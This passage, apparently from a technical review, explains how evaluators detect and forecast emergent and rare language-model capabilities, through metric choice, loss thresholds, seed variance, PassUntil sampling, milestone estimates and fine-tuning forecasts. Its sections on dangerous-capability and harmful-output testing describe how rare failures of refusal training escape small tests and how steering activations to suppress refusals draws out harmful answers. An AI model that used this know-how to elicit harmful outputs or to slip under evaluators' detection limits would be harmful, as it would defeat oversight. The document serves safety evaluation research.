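The last column falls in a straight line, while the middle one barely moves and then shoots up. When the accuracy per token is 0.5, one more percentage point adds 0.02 points to the share of perfect answers. At 0.9 it adds about 4. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$, which gives

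$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx \Big(e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}\Big)^{L}$$

where $L$ is the length of the answer, $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is negative. No part of this formula is abrupt, but for long answers its graph looks much like the published jumps.

A test with few questions makes the effect worse because it will usually miss such rare successes. At a per-token accuracy of 0.5, an evaluator would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one perfect answer.

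Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. As model size increased, accuracy on the longer answers jumped, but the number of tokens that had to be added, deleted or changed to correct the same answers fell smoothly. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts. When the researchers generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model scored above chance. A method called PassUntil takes this further by sampling until a model succeeds.

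Schaeffer and colleagues' evidence from BIG-Bench is weaker. More than 92% of the jumps that a researcher had labelled by hand appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, but this is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the results used those metrics. About 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families also give nearly 90,000 combinations, so some would look like jumps by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced a jump deliberately. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images with an error below a cut-off, they got a sudden gain. This shows that a metric can produce a jump, but not that it produced any particular one. They say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

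If the metric produces the sudden gain on a given task, the precursor is a smooth signal in the model's behaviour. Evaluators could detect it in small models by giving partial credit or asking more questions, without studying the models' internals. However, partial credit may reward a different skill. A model that adds two numbers digit by digit and never carries will get many digits right, but more practice at this will not teach it to carry. The jump also matters to a safety evaluator even if the metric produced it. If one wrong step ruins a dangerous procedure, a user gains little from a model that gets half the steps right and much more from one that usually gets them all right.

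### A threshold that survives other metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by training loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models of different sizes performed about equally well when their losses were equal. On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and a set of school mathematics problems in each language, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed gradually.

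Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with continuous metrics. The average probability of the right option showed the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, did start to improve earlier. This looks like the smooth precursor that Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, since they had made the jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice results disappear by switching to the Brier score. But consider a model that knows nothing and puts all its probability on one option at random. It is right a quarter of the time, for an error of 0, and wrong three quarters of the time, for an error of 2, so its average is 1.5. If it learns to spread its probability evenly, its error on every question is

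$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

The model has halved its score although it still cannot identify the right answers. In Du and colleagues' models, the Brier score did not fall below 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. A smooth curve can therefore mislead an evaluator as much as a jump can, and the LaMDA result needs the same check.

Trouble with lettered options might partly explain the late start on MMLU, but it would not explain the late start on the mathematics problems, which have no options. So the threshold seems real, though performance rises gradually from it rather than jumping. This implies that small models' answers to the benchmark contain no useful precursor of the ability, but that developers can predict when it will appear by forecasting training loss. However, researchers can only locate the threshold using models that have already crossed it. The loss at the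 threshold also depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 means something different in another model family.

### Wrong answers and averages

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that continuous metrics were less help than Schaeffer's 2023 paper had suggested. They tested five model families on a range of multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how closely a model's score correlated with the computing power used to train it. On a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers divided that probability by the total for all the available options, as evaluators usually do, the share fell to 40%. The Brier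 score was no better, and accuracy was worse.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the other 0.6 is split evenly over three wrong options, but incorrectly if one wrong option gets all of it. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires forecasting the probability of the most probable wrong answer as well as that of the right one. Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can change the result on one question without an opposite change elsewhere. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every option of every question. They do not know whether this would work, since the probabilities of the wrong options can vary by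 several orders of magnitude for any given probability of the right one.

They also found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as training compute increases, which weakens the case for a smooth precursor. If the probability of each of four options rises from 1% to 20%, the right answer has become twenty times as likely, but the model has learned only that the reply should be one of the options. The most predictable signal may therefore be a poor measure of the ability an evaluator cares about. The joint rise in probabilities may also explain why Wei and colleagues saw loss on the right answers improve in small models, while Du and colleagues saw the right option's share of the probability stay at chance.

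An average can also hide opposite trends. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) sorted questions by difficulty. On hard questions, performance first fell as models grew and later rose. On easy ones, it rose, then fell, then rose steadily. The trends initially cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat until performance on the easy questions began its steady rise. For example, if accuracy goes from 25% to 35% on the easy half of a test and from 25% to 15% on the hard half, the average is still 25%. Evaluators could find a precursor without new answers or a new metric by plotting easy and hard questions separately. This would not help if every question on the test were too hard for the small models.

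### Luck in training

Most of these plots contain one training run per model size. Training also depends on a random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small networks at each of several sizes to add numbers, changing only the seed within each size. The training examples had up to 35 digits and the test examples had 40.

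At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that mostly failed on the longer sums and one that mostly succeeded. The most common result jumped from low to high at one size, as in the published plots. But the share of networks with an accuracy above 20% mostly rose gradually, and the jump appeared only because success had become the more likely outcome at that size.

Suppose the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success. The jump could come between any two neighbouring sizes, even though the chance of success rises by the same amount at every step. In most other cases, a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded.

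A network still needs enough capacity to learn a task. Networks that succeeded at addition first appeared abruptly, at three layers or at two attention heads per layer. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a similar limit in a retrieval task, which a network cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. Changing the metric cannot remove such a limit. However, Zhao and colleagues found that the limit for addition was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a developer who looks at one run per size would overestimate how large a model has to be.

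To check whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. The results still formed two clusters. As with exact match, one bad token can determine the result, but they also found clusters in ordinary loss in two other experiments.

In one experiment, the final attention layer and output layer of a language model with 0.5 billion parameters were randomly reset, and the model was then trained further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 different seeds. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the models' scores formed two clusters, one near 0% because the models did not produce valid answers, and the other at 25% or more. The loss on the answers was also clustered, and a statistical test found that a split this clear would arise from a single group with a probability below 0.001. With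 a larger model of 1.5 billion parameters, every run scored around or above chance. Most of this variation was in whether the model learned to use the answer format. All the runs also began with the same lower layers, so the experiment is better evidence about luck in learning a format than about luck in acquiring knowledge.

In the other experiment, the researchers trained small networks from scratch, with no shared starting point, to turn statements into questions, again with 80 seeds. The correct rule depends on the grammar of the sentence, but a simpler rule based on word order also fits all the question examples in training. Networks with three layers scored around 70%. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

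On this view, an evaluator should look for precursors across many runs, because the chance of success rises before success becomes typical. If one run in ten succeeds, a developer needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing at least one success. Zhao and colleagues avoided training full-size language models many times because of the cost. A single failed run may contain no trace of the ability, and its training loss would not distinguish it from a successful one. Across 80 seeds, loss on ordinary text formed one smooth cluster, while loss on MMLU did not. So a loss threshold like Du and colleagues' can describe typical runs but cannot guarantee what a particular run will learn.

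### What changes inside the model

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal cause of this luck. They used Pythia, a family of language models with many public checkpoints. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One task was to complete a repeated string of digits. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied a lot between seeds.

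In one 410-million-parameter model, the probability of the right digit stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 within a short interval. Probability is a continuous metric, so no cut-off caused this jump. But 0.1% and 1% both look like zero on a linear plot, so a tenfold rise before the jump would be easy to miss. Plotting the logarithm of the probability would better show whether it had started rising earlier.

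The researchers then compared the first checkpoint that solved the task with the one before it, usually 1,000 training steps earlier. An attention pattern records how much a head draws on each earlier position in the text. They replaced one head's pattern at a time in the earlier checkpoint with its pattern from the later one, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most effective heads together recovered most of the gain. Two of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and to the token that should be copied. They found similar results on three more tasks, including continuing a numbered list and predicting which of two people a sentence should name next.

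The earlier checkpoint therefore already had most of what the task required and lacked mainly the right attention patterns. This precursor inside the model was barely visible in its output. But Baherwani and colleagues needed the later checkpoint to find it. They also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same example they used to measure the recovery, which may overstate how much those heads explain. Because 1,000 steps is less than 1% of Pythia's training, the experiment shows that most of the mechanism was there just before the jump, but not how long it had been there.

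To find out why the timing is so variable, the researchers trained small networks on artificial tasks where the correct attention pattern was known. In the first task, each output bit depended on 3 of 16 input bits. The networks learned one output bit at a time, with a sudden drop in loss for each, and different seeds learned the bits in different orders. When the researchers pushed the attention towards the correct pattern, the network learned almost immediately. In the second task, each cell of a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before it. With 512 cells per row, networks made no progress in 10,000 steps unless the researchers pushed their attention in the same way.

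*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), an article about the same research, compares this to a search. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose 8, and the task was indeed hardest when each output depended on about half the inputs. If every attention head searches separately, a model with more heads has more chances of finding the pattern early. That would explain why larger models learn sooner and more reliably, although when any one of them succeeds still depends on chance. It is unclear how far this applies to dangerous capabilities, since all the language models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple.

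### Smooth totals made of sudden steps

If abilities appear abruptly, it may seem odd that overall loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed an answer in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suggest that a language model learns many separate skills, each of them all at once, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. Suppose the $k$-th most useful skill is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\beta)}$, where $\beta$ is positive, and every skill removes the same amount of loss wherever it applies. After a model has learned $n$ skills, the loss it could still remove is proportional to

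$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\beta)} \approx \frac{n^{-\beta}}{\beta}$$

The total follows a power law, the same kind of smooth curve that developers see. The individual steps are too small and too numerous to show in it. Michaud and colleagues had identified continuing a numbered list as one such skill, and Baherwani and colleagues confirmed that Pythia models learn it abruptly.

A task that needs several of these skills would become possible only when the last one arrived. If a model has each of five necessary skills independently with probability 0.5, it has all five about 3% of the time. At 0.9, the figure is 59%. The arithmetic is the same as for a ten-token answer, except that the parts are abilities a model either has or lacks. Evaluators who know the component skills could get some warning that the task will become possible by testing each skill separately, but they would get no such warning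 for the component skills themselves.

Averaging can also hide sudden changes within a single task. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same model became able to solve different examples of the copying task at different times. The models reused many of the same attention heads across examples. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of important heads for different examples overlapped almost five times as much as random sets would. A test that averages over many such examples would show gradual improvement even though the model became able to solve each one abruptly.

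The shape of a performance curve alone does not show whether a model changed abruptly inside. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, similarly concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but other discontinuities remain, including the split between seeds.

Both effects can also occur in one training run. Suppose a model must produce ten correct tokens, and an attention pattern forms that raises its accuracy per token from 0.5 to 0.9. Its share of perfect answers rises from 0.1% to 35%. The internal change is real, but exact-match scoring barely registered the earlier learning that brought accuracy per token to 0.5. Ordinary training then slowly raises accuracy per token from 0.9 to 0.99 without any new mechanism, and the share of perfect answers rises from 35% to 90%, a larger gain than the first. An evaluator who looked for the new mechanism where the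 score rose most would study the wrong checkpoints.

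## Measuring successes that almost never happen

If a model's success rate rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, most tests will record no successes either before or after the rise. To detect it, evaluators have to estimate very small rates, or work out how high the rate could be when they have seen no successes.

### When every attempt fails

Suppose a model fails a task in all of $n$ independent attempts. If its true success rate is $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval:

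$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, its success rate could still be as high as 3%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, but only for more than 30 cases.

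AI developers often make far fewer attempts at each task. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a report on Google's Gemini that counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in a set number of attempts, which ranged from 5 to 30. A model that fails all 30 attempts could still have a success rate as high as 9.5%, and one that fails all 5 could have a rate as high as 45%. Some reports give a result of 0% without the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate this upper limit.

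Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no safety failures should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. Getting no harmful answers from 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. A test of this size is therefore informative about fairly common behaviour but nearly useless for rare behaviour. The result also applies only to the prompting method the evaluator tried.

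### Sampling until the model succeeds

Evaluators can also keep sampling until they see a success. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, call this method PassUntil. A program generates an answer, checks it, and repeats until $r$ answers have passed. If this takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is

$$\text{PU} = \frac{r}{K}$$

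The researchers set $r$ to 1 or 2 and stopped after 10,000 or 100,000 attempts if the model had not succeeded. With such a small $r$, the estimate is usually too high on average. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, $1/K$ averages about 0.7% instead of 0.1%, because occasional early successes raise the average. Using $(r-1)/(K-1)$ removes this bias but requires $r$ to be at least 2.

The next step is to find a trend across model sizes. For a model with $N$ parameters, Hu and colleagues use essentially the same formula as Schaeffer and colleagues:

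$$\text{PU}(N) \approx e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}, \qquad \log(-\log \text{PU}) = \log c - \alpha \log N$$

so a plot of $\log(-\log \text{PU})$ against $\log N$ is a straight line. Hu and colleagues trained models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters, fitted the line to all but the largest, and used it to predict the largest model's success rate. They trained one series of models on code and another on code and ordinary text. The tasks were writing short programs (HumanEval), reasoning about dates, and naming a film from a row of emojis.

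The simpler version fits one line to the average success rate on the whole test. A second version fits a separate line to each question, because questions differ in difficulty. On one hard programming problem, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the next three succeeded 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81% of the time. For questions with too few successes to fit a line, the second version uses the loss on the correct answer to help estimate the success rate.

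| Task and training text | Actual rate | Predicted from the average | Predicted question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, code only | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| Programs, code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Dates, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Films, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The first prediction in the last column is off by only 0.05%, but the one for films is 19% too high. All the predictions are still good for rates this low, and an ordinary test with one answer per question would probably have found no successes on films or dates. However, the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next one and took only about 2.5 times as much computing power to train. A developer planning a model that uses ten or a hundred times as much computing power would have to extend the line much further.

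PassUntil also requires a task on which guesses almost never succeed. Suppose a model knows the answer in one attempt out of 1,000 and otherwise guesses. On an open-ended task, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. On a four-option question, the model's success rate rises only from 25% to 25.075%, and it would take about 2.6 million attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the difference could come from the model favoring one answer letter.

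Lucky answers are also a problem on some open-ended tasks. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of their 50 film questions because the titles were common words, such as "It", which a model could write by accident. When the success rate is one in 100,000, a few such accidents could account for the whole result.

### Splitting a long task into milestones

Sampling 100,000 times is affordable if each answer is a film title. It isn't if the task is to set up a server or break into a network, which an AI agent (a model that can run commands and react to the results) may need hours to attempt. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore divided such tasks into milestones in 2024. They started the agent at each milestone as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and measured how often it reached the next. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate for the whole task:

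$$P(\text{success}) = P(M_1) \times P(M_2 \mid M_1) \times \dots \times P(M_k \mid M_{k-1})$$

If a task has three steps and the agent completes each one 10% of the time, it completes the whole task 0.1% of the time. An evaluator who runs the whole task 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no success. If they instead ran each step 100 times, they would see about ten successes per step. Multiplying the three step rates would then give an estimate of the whole-task rate that is typically off by about half the true value.

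Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could complete often enough to measure the true success rate directly. They ran each full task and each milestone 100 times. The true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on one task when they counted a run as successful only if the agent had passed every milestone in order, but on seven tasks when they counted any run that ended with the right answer. Under the looser definition, the milestone method consistently underestimated the true rate.

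The method misses agents that reach the goal by another route, so it can underestimate how often they succeed. For example, a programmer can often fix the bugs in a large program in any order. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a strict sequence, so the error would probably be larger on more open-ended tasks. For a safety evaluator, underestimates are worse than overestimates because they make a dangerous agent look harmless.

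Phuong and colleagues used a second method for steps where the agent always failed. The agent proposes several actions, ranked by the probability the model gives them, and a human expert picks the first one that seems useful. Picking the action ranked $i$ multiplies the estimated success rate by $1/(i(i+1))$. This factor is at most one half, even if every proposed action would have worked, so an agent that always succeeds at a ten-step task would get an estimate of 0.1% or less. In Højmark and colleagues' test, these estimates correlated little with the true rates.

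### How many failures certify a low risk

If an agent fails every run at every milestone, there are no successes to multiply. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what such a record implies about an agent that can keep trying. They count each try at a single milestone as one attempt, and find that the risk depends heavily on what happens after a failure.

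Suppose a task has $k$ milestones, the agent passes each with a small probability $p$, and it can make $B$ attempts in total. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs $k$ successes in a row. If it keeps its progress, it needs only $k$ successes at any time. As long as completion remains unlikely, the probabilities are approximately

$$P_{\text{restart}} \approx Bp^k, \qquad P_{\text{keep}} \approx \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!}$$

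Giving an agent ten times as many attempts makes success about ten times as likely if it starts over each time, but about 10,000 times as likely if it keeps its progress through four milestones.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a result from Phuong and colleagues, in which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. They ask how many attempts an agent with this record could make while leaving 97.5% confidence that its risk of completing the task is at most 1%.

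The first step is to find how capable the agent could be, given that it failed forty times in a row. If its success rate $p$ is the same at every milestone, the probability of forty failures is $(1-p)^{40}$. Setting this equal to 2.5% gives $p \approx 8.8\%$, so the probability of passing all four milestones in succession is $0.088^4$, or about 0.006%. Unequal rates could make forty failures equally likely, but they would give a lower probability of passing all four milestones.

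If the agent makes $B$ attempts and starts again after each failure, a run of four successes can end at any of $B-3$ attempts. The risk is therefore at most $(B-3) \times 0.006\%$, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact calculation raises this limit to 185.

An agent that keeps its progress completes the task once it has had four successes. With a success rate of 8.8% per attempt, its probability of completing the task is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the record supports only 10 attempts. In 169 attempts, the probability would be more than 99.9%.

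The same formulas show how many failures an evaluator needs to see before certifying a low risk. Let $\epsilon$ be the highest acceptable risk and $\alpha$ the acceptable probability of wrongly certifying an agent. For small risks, the total number of failures required is approximately

$$n_{\text{restart}} \approx \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\frac{B}{\epsilon}\right)^{1/k}, \qquad n_{\text{keep}} \approx \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{B}{(k!\,\epsilon)^{1/k}}$$

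For a task with four milestones, a million attempts and a highest acceptable risk of one in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 1,200 failures at 97.5% confidence if the agent starts over, and about 16 million if it keeps its progress. Real tasks often lie between these extremes. For example, an intruder who triggers an alarm may lose access to a network but still have a stolen password.

These numbers depend on assumptions that the milestone tests do not check. One is that the agent has no other route to the goal, but Højmark and colleagues found that agents often do. Another is that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was in the tests, whatever has happened before. This assumption can fail if the agent learns from its failures, or if a hidden cause affects all the milestones together. For example, suppose an agent passes all four milestones with one prompt in 20 and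 none with the others. Tests that used a new prompt each time would show a 5% success rate at each milestone. Multiplying these rates gives about six in a million, but the agent would complete the whole task 5% of the time.

### Forecasting rare answers from a small sample

Developers also want to know what a model will do when people send it millions of queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces a given behaviour. This probability can be well above zero even if the query has produced only harmless answers so far.

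The method uses the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample. It transforms each probability $p$ into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and fits a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line predicts the highest probability in a larger set of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions.

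Suppose the top 1% of queries each have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, $-\log p$ falls by a third. If it keeps falling by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the method would predict a highest probability of about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some were far off. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole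 sample.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a model can compute without sampling. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method was right three quarters of the time about whether any query would have an elicitation probability above 50%. The forecasts assume that future queries resemble the sample. People trying to misuse a model will change queries that fail, and Jones and colleagues did not test the forecasts under those conditions.

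In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that sampling one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

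With so many samples, small grading errors matter. A grader that wrongly marks one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful would flag 63% of requests after 10,000 harmless answers to each. Angell and colleagues used the same automatic grader for every model, so the much lower figure for Olmo suggests that such errors do not explain most of the increase for Llama.

They also altered each model's activations to make it refuse less often, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the difference. If the altered model gives an answer 100 times as often as the original, that answer counts for one hundredth as much. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It works because the models could already write the harmful answers but usually refused. If a model lacks a capability, reducing its refusals would probably not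 make successes common enough to measure. The estimates also depend on wording, since innocent rephrasings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### The same rate from different mechanisms

Very different mechanisms can produce a success rate of 0.1%, just as they can produce a near-chance score, and an evaluator could not identify the mechanism by collecting more samples. Reading the failed answers would show whether the model usually refuses, and reading the successful ones might show whether it passed the test by accident. Neither would show which steps of the model's internal computation are unreliable.

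Using a model's internals to estimate the rate does not solve this problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that searches the space of possible activations in stages, each closer to the rare output, and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. The result is still only a probability, and it depends on how well the researchers' statistical model of the activations matches the real ones.

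Knowing the mechanism matters most when an evaluator extends a trend to larger models. Hu and colleagues also tried PassUntil on eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, success rates rose faster with model size than their formula allows, so a forecast based on the smaller models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models failed all 100,000 attempts at every question, which left too few data points to fit a reliable curve.

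Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, which assumes that many steps must all succeed, does not explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if the steps improve at different speeds, the slowest one increasingly limits the model, which then improves more slowly than the formula predicts. They suggest that a model may contain two circuits for the same task. One works better in small models, while the other improves faster with size and eventually takes over. A curve based on two circuits fitted the results better, but it has four adjustable numbers instead of two, and there were at most seven model sizes to fit. They did not look for the two circuits inside the models.

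## Drawing out a weak capability by fine-tuning or intervention

Sampling only measures successes that a model already produces. If a model never succeeds in a practical number of attempts, an evaluator can alter it slightly and test it again, either by fine-tuning it (training the finished model further on examples of the task) or by changing its activations while it runs. If a small alteration is enough to make the model succeed, most of the mechanism was probably there already, and a larger model may not need the alteration. However, the alteration itself may have supplied the ability.

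### The emergence law

Du and colleagues could locate the training loss at which an ability appears only by using models that had already passed it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict this point from models that still scored near chance. They tested checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on MMLU, school mathematics problems (GSM8K), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA). With a few worked examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints all scored near chance, while the two larger models rose above it before training ended.

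After fine-tuning on a task, weaker checkpoints also scored above chance. The more fine-tuning examples they had, the weaker a checkpoint could be and still succeed. Snell and colleagues describe the scores with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

$$\text{score} = A\max(E - L,\,0) + B$$

Here $L$ is the checkpoint's loss on its original training text, $B$ is the score at the floor, $A$ is the slope and $E$ is the loss at which the score starts to rise. Better models have lower losses, so a higher $E$ means that weaker models can do the task. The emergence law describes how $E$ depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$:

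$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

The researchers estimated $k$, $\alpha$, $C$, $A$ and $B$ together, using only the smallest model's checkpoints. To predict when prompting alone would work, they set $D$ to the number of worked examples in the prompt.

For example, if $k = 0.01$, $\alpha = 2$ and $C = 1.8$, the threshold is a loss of 2.53 with 5,000 examples, 2.19 with 500, and 1.83 with 5. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.1 would see it fail when prompted with five examples but succeed after fine-tuning on 500. The law predicts that prompting will start to work when the loss falls to 1.83.

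### How accurate the forecasts were

| Task | Predicted threshold (loss) | Actual threshold | 90% interval | Longest lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 1.825–1.869 | 4.3× |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 1.813–2.003 | 3.9× |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 1.712–1.804 | 2.3× |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.9× |

The thresholds and intervals come from forecasts that used all the small model's checkpoints. To find the longest lead, Snell and colleagues removed the latest checkpoints one by one and took the earliest forecast that succeeded. On GSM8K, that was the forecast with four checkpoints removed, although the one with three removed narrowly failed. A lead of 4.3× means the first model above the threshold used 4.3 times as much training compute as the best model in the forecast.

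A forecast counted as successful if it was within 0.1 of the actual loss, which is a generous margin. In LLaMA 2, a different model family, the 13-billion-parameter and 34-billion-parameter models differ in loss by 0.1, and the larger one took about 2.6 times as much compute to train. The MMLU forecast with the 4.3× lead was off by 0.076, so its error could account for a large part of that lead.

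The intervals were also too narrow, since the actual threshold fell outside them on two of the four tasks. On CoLA, the ability appeared in models weaker than any the interval covered, which is the more dangerous error for a safety evaluator.

Small changes to the data could make a forecast badly wrong. The researchers fine-tuned on two random samples of examples at each size. On CommonsenseQA, forecasting from only the first sample gave an error of 1.56, and from only the second, 0.035. Leaving out the latest checkpoint gave an error of 0.99, and the 90% interval was far from the true value. An evaluator making a real forecast would not know the true value, so they would have to repeat the forecast with different samples and checkpoints and distrust it if the results differed.

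Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they could not check. The three LLaMA 2 models they tested, the largest with 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. They used the law to predict that this family would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with an interval from about 250 to 500 billion. A different method of estimating the uncertainty widened the interval to 225–830 billion.

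Predicting a capability only a fourfold increase in compute ahead gives little warning. OpenAI has predicted a large model's performance from small models trained with 1,000 times less compute, but only on tasks where the small models already had some success.

### Evidence from other models

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt found the same shift in a much wider range of models. They tested 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and measured the shift in those from before November 2023. Without fine-tuning, MMLU scores started to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² training operations. After fine-tuning on 6,400 examples, they started to rise at 5.6 × 10²¹, and after 64,000 examples at 5.6 × 10²⁰, about one twenty-third of the original figure. The researchers did not try to forecast large models from small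 ones, so their results support the shift but do not test the emergence law. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues cite only the original experiments for that law.

Much of the shift on MMLU seems to come from learning the question format. The fine-tuning examples came from other multiple-choice tests, so they would have taught the models few of the facts MMLU tests. Before fine-tuning, newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher than older ones trained with the same compute. This advantage almost disappeared when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts instead of asking for a letter. On two other tests, newer models had no clear advantage in the original format but led by 11 or 12 points when the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's lettered format. The older models apparently contained much of the necessary knowledge but could not use it to answer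 in that format.

Forecasts can also go wrong because developers increasingly include questions and instructions in the original training text. This can shift the model size at which an ability appears, just as fine-tuning does. All the Pythia models scored around chance on MMLU, while Qwen 1.5, whose training text included instructions, scored far higher. After the same fine-tuning, both families followed a similar trend. If a developer made a forecast using models like Pythia and then added instructions to the next model's training text, the ability could appear at a much smaller size than predicted.

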